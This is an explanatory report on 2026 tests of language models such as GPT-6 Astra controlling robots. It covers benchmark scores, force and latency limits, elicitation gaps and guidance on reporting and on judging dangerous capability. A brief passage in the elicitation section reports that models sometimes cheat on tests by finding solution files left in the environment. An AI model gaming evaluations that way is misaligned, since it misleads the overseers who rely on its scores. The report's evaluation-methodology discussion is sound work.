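*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), an October report from a team led by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, tested Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks. Astra succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on SIMPLE, a humanoid benchmark, and on the LIBERO family, which includes the LIBERO-PRO tests that most VLAs failed. It reached 87.3% on DexJoCo, where the robot has a hand with fingers, and 81.9% on RoboDojo.

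Two conditions raised most of these scores. Before each test, Astra studied recorded demonstrations of the task and wrote itself a package of notes, reference motions and small programs. During the test, it could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. On RoboDojo, both made a large difference:

| Condition on RoboDojo | Success |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations, usual number of steps | 15.6% |
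| Demonstrations, usual number of steps | 29.7% |
| Demonstrations, up to ten times as many steps | 81.9% |

The first two figures come from a separate comparison, so the differences are approximate. The extra steps account for most of the gain. Astra often detects that a grasp has failed and tries something else, but the usual step limit can stop it before the second or third try works.

The demonstrations help less when a task is unlike the ones recorded. Astra had its lowest success rate on a group of RoboDojo tasks that has no demonstrations of its own. Extra steps helped little on a benchmark of long navigation tasks, where Astra sometimes lost track of its plan and wandered. They also can't undo a spill. In one attempt, the cup tipped over early, and Astra stood it up and went on pouring, but the liquid on the table had already ruined the task.

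### Eight real robots

On real hardware, the same team gave Astra neither advantage. They tested it on eight robots, ranging from single arms to a Unitree G1 humanoid, and showed it no demonstrations. A person wrote a description of each robot, including details such as joint limits and camera positions, and sometimes added advice on where to grip an object. Attempts were normally limited to 60 minutes rather than to a number of steps, and an operator held an emergency stop throughout.

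| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Pick up and place rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Turn, walk to a target and stop (humanoid) | 3 of 3 |
| Pick up an object and drop it elsewhere (humanoid) | 2 of 3 |
| Fold a cloth (one type of arm) | 2 of 4 |
| Navigate and search (one wheeled robot) | 9 of 23 |
| Insert a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |

Eleven failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in four, but the difference from the first row is far too large to be chance. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) gives a similar summary of another evaluation, on RoboDojo, in which Astra understood tasks well but had trouble with precise control.

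Retrying is also riskier on a real robot. Two of the three plug attempts on a PiPER arm ended in a joint collision fault that Astra could not clear. Another robot's finger motors stalled when it repeatedly tried to grasp objects. Astra had no measurement of the load on the motors, and its only safeguard was a temperature limit it had set itself. The hand reached that limit at 62 °C. Both of a third robot's attempts to collect flowers ended when its torso overheated.

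Success can also depend heavily on the person preparing the test. Using the fingered hand, Astra failed all three attempts to grasp an object when it had to work out the finger positions itself, but succeeded in all three when it could use grasps that a person had written.

Astra got around a poor view without such help when it had to put a flower in a vase. The gripper held the stem from above, so the wrist camera couldn't see the vase's mouth. With one arm, Astra dropped the flower beside the vase. On a two-armed robot, it moved the free arm until that arm's camera showed the mouth, and then put the flower in. A good view can be enough for this task because the mouth of a vase leaves much more room for error than a socket does.

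### Why a plug is harder than a block

A block dropped a centimetre or more off centre can still land in a bowl, but the pins of a plug might have only 0.2 mm of clearance in their holes. The camera from the earlier example has a focal length of 500 pixels, so one pixel covers 0.8 mm at a distance of 40 cm. The pins can appear to be over the holes when they are about to hit the plate beside them. A closer camera gives a sharper view, but the plug usually hides the holes in the last few millimetres.

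Force provides the missing information. Pins that have landed on the plate push straight back, while pins rubbing against one side of their holes also push sideways. A person can feel the difference and shift the plug without looking.

A robot that receives only positions may instead push too hard. A typical position controller behaves like a stiff spring:

F = K · (x_target − x),

where x is the position of the hand, x_target is the position that the model has requested, and K is the stiffness. Say K is 20 newtons per millimetre and the pins are stuck on the plate. If the model asks for a position 5 mm further in, the arm pushes with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object. The model wanted the plug to go in, but its command put no limit on the force. Collision faults like those on the PiPER arm are a plausible result.

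One remedy is to soften the spring. At 0.5 newtons per millimetre, the same mistake produces only 2.5 newtons, though that may be too little to push in a plug that is correctly lined up. Another is to make force the target and let the controller choose the speed:

v = c · (F_target − F),

where F is the measured force, v is the hand's speed into the socket and c is a positive constant. With a target of 10 newtons, the hand moves forward until it meets that much resistance and then stops. Marc Raibert and John Craig's *hybrid position/force control*, published in 1981, controls force in some directions and position in others. The hand can press gently towards the socket while it searches from side to side for the holes. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which pairs simulated and real tests of Astra, cites this work.

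The correction has to be fast. If the target moves into the plate at 5 cm a second and K is 20 newtons per millimetre, the force rises by 1,000 newtons a second and passes 30 newtons after 0.03 seconds. A controller that reads the force a thousand times a second can stop the arm in time, but a language model that takes three seconds to reply cannot.

A slow model could still insert a plug by moving in steps of 0.1 mm. Each step adds at most 2 newtons, so the model could read the force after every step and change direction. Moving 5 mm would take 50 steps, or two and a half minutes at three seconds each, not counting the search for the holes. This method also requires a force reading, so the eleven failures don't show that Astra would fail with a suitable sensor and a command such as "push until you feel 10 newtons". Repeating the trials with both would measure how much of the problem is an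 interface gap.

Thin cloth is hard to pick up by the edge because the gripper has to go almost down to the table. On one of the arms, touching the table triggered a protective stop that usually ended the attempt. Cloth also changes shape as the robot lifts it, so the robot can grasp it in the right place and still fold it badly.

### Seconds between commands

The pendulum described earlier shows why some tasks cannot wait for a language model. If the rod starts at a small lean θ₀ and at rest, with the motor off, its lean after t seconds is approximately

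θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(√9.8 · t).

The function cosh is the average of a growing exponential and a shrinking one, and after a fraction of a second the growing one is much larger. A lean of 0.01 radians, or 0.6°, becomes about 0.11 radians after one second. The rod falls to horizontal in just under two seconds.

In the tests by Berman and colleagues, the legged robots needed about 83 commands a second to balance, and the models managed at most 0.4. A leaning rod released from rest increases its lean by less than 0.1% between commands sent 83 times a second, but at 0.4 a second it falls past horizontal before the next command.

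Even an ideal choice of settings cannot make up for a long delay. Take the balancing rule from before, u = −kp·θ − kd·ω, and suppose that its readings of angle and speed arrive τ seconds late. No values of kp and kd can keep the rod balanced unless

τ < √(2L / g),

where L is the length of the rod and g is 9.8. For a 1 m rod the limit is 0.45 seconds, which happens to be the time an object takes to fall 1 m. For a 10 cm rod it is 0.14 seconds. Better reasoning can help a model write a good balancing rule, but it doesn't relax this limit, and longer reasoning makes the delay worse.

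Astra can stack objects with an arm bolted to a table because the arm can hold still while the model thinks, but the work is very slow. On RoboDojo, the usual step limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, while Astra's computation took 55 minutes on average. With the extended limit, an attempt averaged more than three hours. On one of the LIBERO benchmarks that Astra nearly solves, an attempt took almost an hour and used about a million tokens, which cost about a dollar by the team's rule of thumb. On the real humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single attempt to move an object took over an hour.

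Most simulators stop the clock while the model is thinking. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also describes a simulated apartment where the clock keeps running. While cooking an egg, Astra watched through the robot's head camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. The decision took 8 seconds, but the burner wasn't off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and by then the egg had charred. The 8 seconds explain only a small part of the delay, but Astra had planned as though the egg would not keep cooking in the meantime.

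Astra also had to find out how some objects in the apartment worked. It kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap instead of turning it, and the sink overflowed. In another attempt, it opened a refrigerator and held the door with one arm, but the robot was standing where the door blocked its other arm from reaching the bacon. When it let go of the handle to reach inside, the door swung shut. Astra had planned for the gripper and the handle, but not for the space the door and the rest of the robot would need. These were a few selected episodes, so they don't show how common such failures are.

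### Dividing the work with a faster controller

Robot engineers handle the difference in speed by having the slow model make decisions while a faster program controls movement. Some call the reasoning model *System 2* and a learned policy such as a VLA *System 1*, names borrowed from psychology, and add *System 0* for the software that handles balance and motors. On the real humanoid, Astra had no System 1. It sent walking speeds to the manufacturer's controller and sent target angles for the arm joints directly. Because the controller kept the robot balanced, Astra could walk it to a target in all three attempts, even though the model replies only every few seconds, which is too slow to balance a humanoid.

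Adding a System 1 can improve the movement itself. The SenseTime-led team paired Astra with π0.5 on RoboDojo and counted the tokens that Astra used:

| Who controls the robot | Success | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% | – |
| Astra sets subgoals, π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.8% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| π0.5 proposes, Astra checks every action | 23.6% | 7.7 |
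| π0.5 proposes, Astra checks four actions at a time | 25.8% | 2.8 |
| π0.5 proposes, Astra checks and has studied demonstrations | 54.2% | 19.3 |

Checking π0.5's movements helped, but setting subgoals for it didn't, so a lack of planning was not what held it back. When Berman and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with earlier models in July, the supervisor and VLA together did worse on the standard tasks than the VLA alone. Astra is a better supervisor, but it also had an easier job, because π0.5 failed 93% of the time and so had few successes for a supervisor to disrupt.

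*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (September 2026) had π0.5 propose 50 steps at a time. Astra could run up to the first 15 or substitute a correction of up to five steps. About 86% of the steps the robot carried out came from π0.5. That share is weak evidence of which model mattered more, since one well-placed correction can save a grasp.

The form of the commands also affects success. Without a VLA, Astra succeeded in 9.7% of attempts on RoboDojo when it gave joint angles, 15.6% when it gave gripper positions, and 18.1% when it gave directions and distances. Success fell to 11.4% when it sent four gripper movements at a time without looking in between. When Astra could choose to send one to four movements at a time, success rose to 20.0%, and it used less than half as many tokens as when it sent one at a time. It could move quickly through open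 space and look more often near an object.

A fast controller can also give the model feedback on how accurately the robot moved. In RoboColiseum, a set of simulated tests from October 2026, the software reported the difference between each requested movement and the actual movement. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, removing this feedback lowered success at following instructions from 90% to 80%. It also raised the average number of decisions from 16.7 to 35.6 and the average time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. The drop in success may be due to chance, but the robot clearly needed more corrections without the feedback.

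RoboColiseum compared Astra with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Opus 5.5 and Astra practically tied overall, at 76.3% and 76.0%. The general models did better than specialised robot policies at following instructions and spatial understanding. On general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring, all four scored below a specialised policy called Paimon.

Some of those failures had nothing to do with force or speed. In one test, a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. After the testers added a hint to grip the handles, the robot lifted the pot with both hands. Any of these models could presumably have said that a pot has handles for lifting, so the model seems not to have used knowledge it had.

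Researchers disagree about whether robots will keep needing two models. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could do both reasoning and movement well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton is more doubtful, because Astra is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. Astra is also far too large to run on board, so a robot that lost its internet connection would still need a small model of its own.

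### Results from November

These limits have already shifted. Artificial Analysis previewed AA-Robotics v0.1, a test with physical arms, in October, and published AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1 on November 25, 2026. The simulated test is the one in which every model could walk a humanoid to a goal after five practice episodes. It has ten tasks, each with ten scored attempts. The models control the robot through a coding agent and can earn up to 100 points per attempt, with partial credit for progress.

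| Model | Score | Full successes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, which requires contact because the part must be fully seated. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, all the models together put only five dishes in the rack, and no attempt at the laundry task ended with an item in the washing machine. Reasoning about the goal was not the obstacle there. Piano keys and abacus beads are rigid and move in one way, whereas a garment can fold, slip or catch on the edge of the drum.

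The clearest evidence of progress on real robots comes from Ember-0, a benchmark from the robot infrastructure company XDOF with 16 tasks for a two-armed robot. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of its attempts and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% two months later. XDOF runs six identical stations and repeats every task 30 times, for 480 attempts in all, so chance cannot explain the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

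Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one rating for each model. If one model's rating is D points higher than another's, the odds that it will do better on the same benchmark are

10^(D/400) to 1.

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks between August 2025 and August 2026, but the leader's odds on them rose 21-fold in the following three months. *GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) and other September reports that Astra failed at fine work may therefore be out of date for the newest models.

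Language models still fail most of the hardest tasks on real robots. In the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, the best model completes one in ten real-robot tasks, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. Playground forecasts that if progress continues for a year at the pace since September, the best model will complete nine in ten, each taking about 3 minutes and $12 in tokens. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter.

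The projected savings come entirely from failing less often. If ten attempts of 3 minutes and $11.50 each yield one success, that success takes 30 minutes and costs $115. If nine of the ten succeed, each success takes little more time and money than a single attempt. The attempts themselves don't get faster, so a task that requires a reaction within half a second would remain out of reach unless a local controller handled it. The optimistic figure also assumes that three months of unusually fast progress will continue at the same pace for a whole year.

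### Whether the skill comes from robot data

A general model might be good at controlling robots because skills it learned for other purposes, such as writing code and reasoning about space, carry over. Or its developer might have trained it on robot data, in which case it resembles a very large VLA more than it first appears to.

There is good evidence that general skills matter. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those with better scores on 13 coding benchmarks usually controlled robots better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. This is unsurprising, because a coding agent controls the robot by writing programs. Astra also improved sharply at tasks that involve no robot, including 3D modelling and the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. It moves a spare arm to get a better view, and it is unlikely to have learned this by copying demonstrations. The people who record demonstrations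 usually watch the scene with their own eyes and rarely move a robot's camera to see around an obstacle.

The newest models fit this account less well. Playground drew a trend line through the coding and robot scores of 13 models released before October 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above that line, or about nine times the expected odds, and Claude Fable 5.2 rates 190 points above it, or about three times. Also adjusting for general intelligence hardly changes either figure. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 317 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, although its average percentile on the coding tests is only 7 points higher (86 against 79). Gemini 4 Carbon improved much more on coding, with an average percentile of 84 against 64 for Gemini 4 Argon, but its robot rating is only 70 points higher.

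Playground believes that developers are now fine-tuning their models for robots, though it says it cannot identify the cause from its public results. A model can also rise above the line because of skills that coding tests barely measure. For example, it would do so if it got better at judging distances in images, whether from robot recordings or from practice at 3D modelling.

The argument for robot data is also weaker for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-6.2 Astra. By Playground's figures, the trend line predicts a rating of 1,669 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and a lower one for GPT-6 Astra, which had lower coding scores. GPT-6 Astra's actual rating was about 1,734, at least 65 points above the line. Earlier models were typically within 90 to 160 points of the line, depending on the coding benchmark. GPT-6 Astra was probably one of the models used to fit the line, which would have pulled the line towards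 its rating and made the gap smaller.

Astra's success on eight different robots does not settle the question either, because all of them use commercially available parts that could appear in recordings. A better test would compare Astra on a common arm and a newly built one, with the same gripper, cameras and tasks. The new arm would have an unusual arrangement of joints and its own command convention, explained in the prompt. If Astra did much worse on the new arm even though the software handled the joint angles, that would suggest it had learned from recordings of familiar robots. If it did equally well, its skill would be more general, whatever data it came from.

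## Elicitation gaps: how far a test can understate a model

GPT-6 Astra's success rate on RoboDojo depended heavily on how many steps the testers allowed, although the model and its commands stayed the same. A low score may therefore reflect how the testers ran a model more than what it can do.

*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, tools, memory, extra attempts or some further training. In the notation S(M, I, H) from the first section, let H₀ be the default harness and H₁ to Hₙ the others that someone has tried, counting settings such as the step limit as part of the harness. The *elicitation gap* is

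max S(M, I, Hᵢ) − S(M, I, H₀),

where the maximum is over i = 0, 1, …, n. On RoboDojo, Astra scored 15.6% by default and 81.9% with extra steps and recorded demonstrations, a gap of about 66 percentage points.

### Why a score is a lower bound

Nobody can try every possible harness, so the best result so far is a lower bound on what the model can do. Another harness might raise it, and unless the score is perfect, nobody can be sure it is the model's maximum.

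This reasoning applies to true success rates, but a measured rate can also be too high. Suppose testers try 20 harnesses with 35 attempts each, and the model's true success rate is 50% with all of them. The best of the 20 will still score about 66% on average, by luck alone. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the harness on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes, suggests exploring with two to five tasks, tuning on 70% to 80% of the total and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. A score is also not a lower bound on the model's ability if the model cheated to get it. The same guidance warns that models sometimes do this, for example by finding solution files left in the test environment.

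The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much a model's test results depend on the number of tokens it may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Some tasks took up to 50 million. AISI also estimates each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

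A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens. AISI calls a score that is still rising when the tokens run out "a lower bound, not the ceiling". AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in computation improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no plateau. The gains must stop eventually because the score has a maximum, but none of the study's budgets was large enough to show where.

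More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that repeated submissions helped on most benchmarks, while the value of larger token budgets and parallel attempts varied. Astra's robot results fit this pattern, since extra steps helped with failed grasps but did little for long navigation tasks.

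### One model, two harnesses

The clearest example of an elicitation gap is Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. ARC Prize ran the model in September 2026 at six levels of reasoning effort, each under two harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |
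| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |

Under the Standard harness, Astra loses its hidden reasoning after each turn, so it has to work from its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own model. It passes the hidden reasoning back with the next request, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and uses *compaction* to condense the earlier part of a long conversation.

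With the adapter, scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9% across effort levels, and these differences may be chance because ARC Prize runs each test once. Under the Standard harness, more effort generally helped, perhaps because Astra took better notes or worked out again what it had lost. Astra could evidently learn the games at every effort level, but the Standard harness made it hard to keep what it learned.

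ARC Prize doesn't report how much of the gain comes from the preserved reasoning and how much from the rest of the adapter. The score rose by 61.5 points even with no reasoning effort, a setting where there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, which hints that both matter. Running the adapter with one feature switched off at a time would show how much each contributes.

With the adapter, Astra also finished about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and effort level that it solved under both harnesses. At maximum effort with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

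Both scores are valid. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal conditions, which a fair comparison needs. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows what a customer could get from Astra with the features OpenAI supplies. Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2% in November beats Astra's 62.7%, since both come from the Standard harness, but comparing it with Astra's 99.9% from the adapter would compare harnesses as much as models.

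### CaP-Agent0, piece by piece

On ARC-AGI-3, better memory closed almost the whole gap. Robot programming needed more. Fu and colleagues built CaP-Agent0 to see how far they could improve a model's robot programs without training the model or giving it high-level functions. It has four parts:

1. **Repeated turns.** The model can revise its program after seeing the output, which had already helped most models in the earlier tests. On cube stacking, the three strongest mostly succeeded on the first turn and used later turns for recovery.
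2. **Written descriptions of visual changes.** These come from a second model, as in the earlier tests, and they helped more than printed output alone. With them, Gemini 3 Pro could do about as well with low-level functions as with high-level ones.
3. **A skill library.** The researchers collected the successful low-level programs of all 12 models on the seven tasks and had Gemini 3 Pro pick out code that kept recurring. The result was nine functions, including one that selects a grasp from above.
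4. **Several models in parallel.** At each turn the system requests nine candidate programs, either all from one model or three each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model call merges them into one.

The first two gains are the best isolated, because the researchers tested them on many models. They tested the library and the parallel requests only with Gemini 3 Pro, in a system that already had the written descriptions, so these two additions could contribute more or less in a simpler system. One example shows how parallel drafts can help. A single draft for restacking cubes had no plan for a bad suggestion from the grasp planner until after it failed, whereas a merged draft had one from the start.

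The complete system matched or beat human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, but it was slower. With high-level functions, an average cube-stacking trial took 20 seconds with a single program, 61 seconds with repeated turns, and 114 seconds with both repeated turns and written descriptions.

*LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks* reports that CaP-Agent0 averaged 18% on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, compared with 13% for π0.5, the best VLA tested. Nearly all of CaP-Agent0's advantage came from tasks with changed instructions, where it averaged 16% and π0.5 about 1%. On tasks with moved objects, π0.5 did slightly better. Some of CaP-Agent0's failures began in the software it called. When it searched for the "alphabet soup can", the program that finds objects in images often returned the tomato sauce. Better software could raise the 18% without changing the language model, so that score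 is a lower bound too.

### Training as elicitation

Fu and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's cube-stacking programs with a reinforcement learning method they call CaP-RL. They applied it to three tasks, with 50 rounds of training for each.

| Task | Before training | After training | Program written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube (simulation) | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack two cubes (simulation) | 4% | 44% | 73% |
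| Wipe up a spill (simulation) | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube (real arm) | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack two cubes (real arm) | 12% | 76% | 84% |

During training, the model received exact object positions from the simulator, but in the tests it received positions estimated from camera images. If training had also used estimates, a correct program could have failed because of an error in a position, and training would then have discouraged good code.

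Training changes M itself, so one could say that these gains belong to a new model. How the method works is a reason to count at least part of them as elicitation. It samples a group of programs for the same task and gives program i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the program's reward, r̄ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. Suppose that two programs out of eight succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The successes get a weight of +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight fail, the rewards are equal and there is nothing to reinforce. With rewards for complete success only, the method can amplify only what the model already does occasionally. At a success rate of 4%, about 28% of such groups would contain a success, which is enough to start from.

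The trained model also handled variants such as putting a tennis ball on a cube, so it had not simply memorised one program. Training may have taught it to pick up a cube before placing it, or may have made it use an order of steps it already knew. This is the same question, k against u, as in the bandit games.

### Once, or on average

A model that succeeds at a task once can do it, but may not be able to do it reliably. Drone-Bench, the 2026 test of software for a drone that finds and follows a person, measures both. Anthropic and Andon Labs report that in ten simulated runs per sub-task, models matched the baseline at least once on four of the five sub-tasks. Averaged over its runs, Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched it on only three. Models reached that level of consistency about six months after one first beat the baseline in a single run.

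If each run has a chance p of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

With p = 10%, this is 65%, so a model can easily pass in its best run and fail nine times out of ten.

Which figure matters depends on how people will use the model. The models in Drone-Bench write software, and someone who can test ten versions in a simulator may need only one to be good. A search-and-rescue team that asks for new software during an emergency needs a model that usually gets it right. Anthropic and Andon Labs expect pressure to treat human oversight as an unnecessary cost once models reliably pass such a baseline. A decision to remove the human pilot should therefore rest on average and worst-case performance, while a single success is useful as an early warning. The six-month lag comes from one benchmark and one office, though, and newer models may close it faster.

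### When the harness supplies the skill

Better elicitation can overstate a model's abilities when the harness supplies some of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send valid actions, but the harness's designers had evidently supplied the strategy. ARC Prize keeps such harnesses off its official leaderboard for this reason.

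The Provider Adapter is different because it contains nothing about the games. It preserves what Astra worked out, and it helped across a set of private games, so Astra deserves the credit for the strategy. PRO-LONG, in which Astra wrote its own maze solvers, falls in between. The human players could not run code, and ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG's results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

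CaP-Agent0 is harder to classify. The researchers built its skill library from successful programs that 12 models wrote for seven tasks, then tested the system on the same seven tasks. A weak model given the library would be using stronger models' work. A second model writes the descriptions and can also do some of the planning. The LIBERO-PRO results are evidence that the system works beyond the original tasks, though at a much lower success rate. A stricter test would build the library from six tasks and try it on the seventh.

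People can also supply the missing skill. In a real-robot demonstration, CaP-Agent0 failed to pick up an apple. A person typed that it had grasped too high, and the second attempt worked. The model turned the hint into correct code, but the person had diagnosed the error.

One way to measure a harness's contribution is to keep the harness and replace the model with a much weaker one. If the weaker model scores nearly as well, the harness accounts for most of the performance, but a much lower score means the stronger model contributes a lot. Testing the harness on tasks its designers have never seen is a useful second check.

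### What an evaluation should report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The results so far suggest at least six things that a report on a model controlling a robot or tool should state:

| Item | What to state | An example of the difference it makes |
|---|---|---|
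| Interface | Observations, commands, and whether the clock stops while the model thinks | Without distance readings, Qwen-3.8-27B fell from 79.4% to 0% on a real arm |
| Tools | Every program the model can call, and its known errors | CaP-Agent0's object finder confused two cans |
| Memory | What carries over from one turn to the next | Astra scored 62.7% or 98.6% at maximum effort |
| Attempts | How many, and whether the score is the best or the average | Fable 5 matched the drone baseline on four sub-tasks or three |
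| Human help | Hints, hand-written movements and interventions | With a fingered hand, Astra grasped an object in 0 of 3 attempts or 3 of 3 |
| Cost | Money, time and tokens, at more than one budget | AISI's time horizon was about 2 hours or 14 |

ARC Prize already does much of this in its testing policy. It labels the harness for each result, declares any tools, calculates costs from public prices and publishes replays of the games. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that evaluators should record which settings they tried and discarded, and which company served the model. The company matters because two companies can run the same model with different input length limits, or with its weights rounded more coarsely, and get different results. The network also asks for full logs and a margin of error.

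That guidance formally excludes agents that use tools over long tasks, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It refers evaluators of agents to other documents, including an example protocol from METR, an independent evaluator. Princeton researchers told NIST in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that findings on agent reliability are also directly relevant to the agency's draft. None of this is specific to robots. A report on a robot test would also need to cover camera positions, resets and hardware damage.

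### Judging whether a model is dangerous

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something harmful, but even a hundred failures under the tested conditions don't rule out success under others. A developer who claims a model is safe because it can't do something therefore needs stronger elicitation than one who only wants to advertise an ability.

A test can greatly understate a model's abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. A dangerous model tested carelessly could therefore appear only as capable as one trained with far less compute.

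AISI recommends matching elicitation effort to the people who might misuse the model, since they differ in skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computers. For a group A, the relevant quantity is the maximum of S(M, I, H) over the harnesses that A could build or buy. An amateur may use ordinary prompts and free tools. A well-funded group could write its own control software, run many copies of the model and train it further. Either could have a conventional controller fly a drone instead of the model.

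A test can also understate a model by allowing too few attempts. A model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts has an 82% chance of failing all ten attempts in a test, which would make it look harmless. Someone who can make 100 attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. This is a realistic threat when failures have few consequences and go unnoticed, as in a simulator, but less so when each failure wrecks a drone or alerts the target.

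Safeguards can lower a measured score too. If a model refuses a task, an automatic grader may record a failure even though the model could have done the task and someone might find a way around the refusal. Under the International Network's guidance, evaluators should state whether safeguards were on and describe any attempts to bypass them. Testing with safeguards off is more informative about capability.

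Evaluators can't try every harness, so AISI's working approach is to look for a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks as the budget grows. If it does, the test has not reached the limit of the model's ability, and any decision based on the score should allow for the model being more capable than it showed. Even if the results plateau, the test will need repeating, because tokens get cheaper and people keep writing better harnesses for models already in use. AISI also found that newer models gain more from large budgets. For models released over the previous year, the growth in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a small budget can understate the rate of progress as well as the current level.

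Elicitation can also overstate how dangerous a model is, because a harness that already contains a working attack would make almost any model look dangerous. Evaluators can guard against this by giving the same harness to an older model that is already public, and to people working without a model. The new model adds to the risk only to the extent that it outperforms both.

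## Acting confidently on a false picture

Better tools and more attempts let a model do more, including more damage when it is wrong about its surroundings. A model that is unsure whether it sees a wall or a doorway can stop and look again or ask someone, but a model that is sure of the wrong answer has no reason to do either.

### Four false beliefs

In each of these cases, the model had a false belief about its situation and acted on it without hesitating:

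| Model and robot | What the model believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, drone | There was a doorway ahead | It was a wall |
| Claude Opus 4.6, robot dog | A trash can was off to the left, out of the way | The can was directly in front |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, robot dog | The table was beyond a glass door | The table was behind the robot, and the glass reflected it |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, robot arm | The tower (probably) still needed work | The tower was finished |

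Fable 5's error came from its own faulty 3D reconstruction of the office, which also caused errors in its localisation and navigation. A false picture is much less dangerous in testing than in flight, and in another part of the same project it did no harm. Anthropic and Andon Labs describe a run in which Fable 5 drew a plan of what it thought the test environment for following a person looked like, then used it to try out its program before submitting it. The plan differed from the real environment but still helped Fable 5 catch some easy bugs.

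Opus 4.6 treated the can as safe to ignore because it was to the left of a crosshair in the middle of the camera image. This test is wrong because it ignores the robot's width. Suppose the robot is 30 cm wide and the can is 20 cm wide. The can's centre must be at least 25 cm from the centre of the robot's path for the two to miss each other. With the camera described earlier, which has a focal length of 500 pixels, 25 cm is 125 pixels at a distance of 1 m. A can at that distance and 50 pixels left of the crosshair is only 10 cm from the centre of the path, so the robot will hit it.

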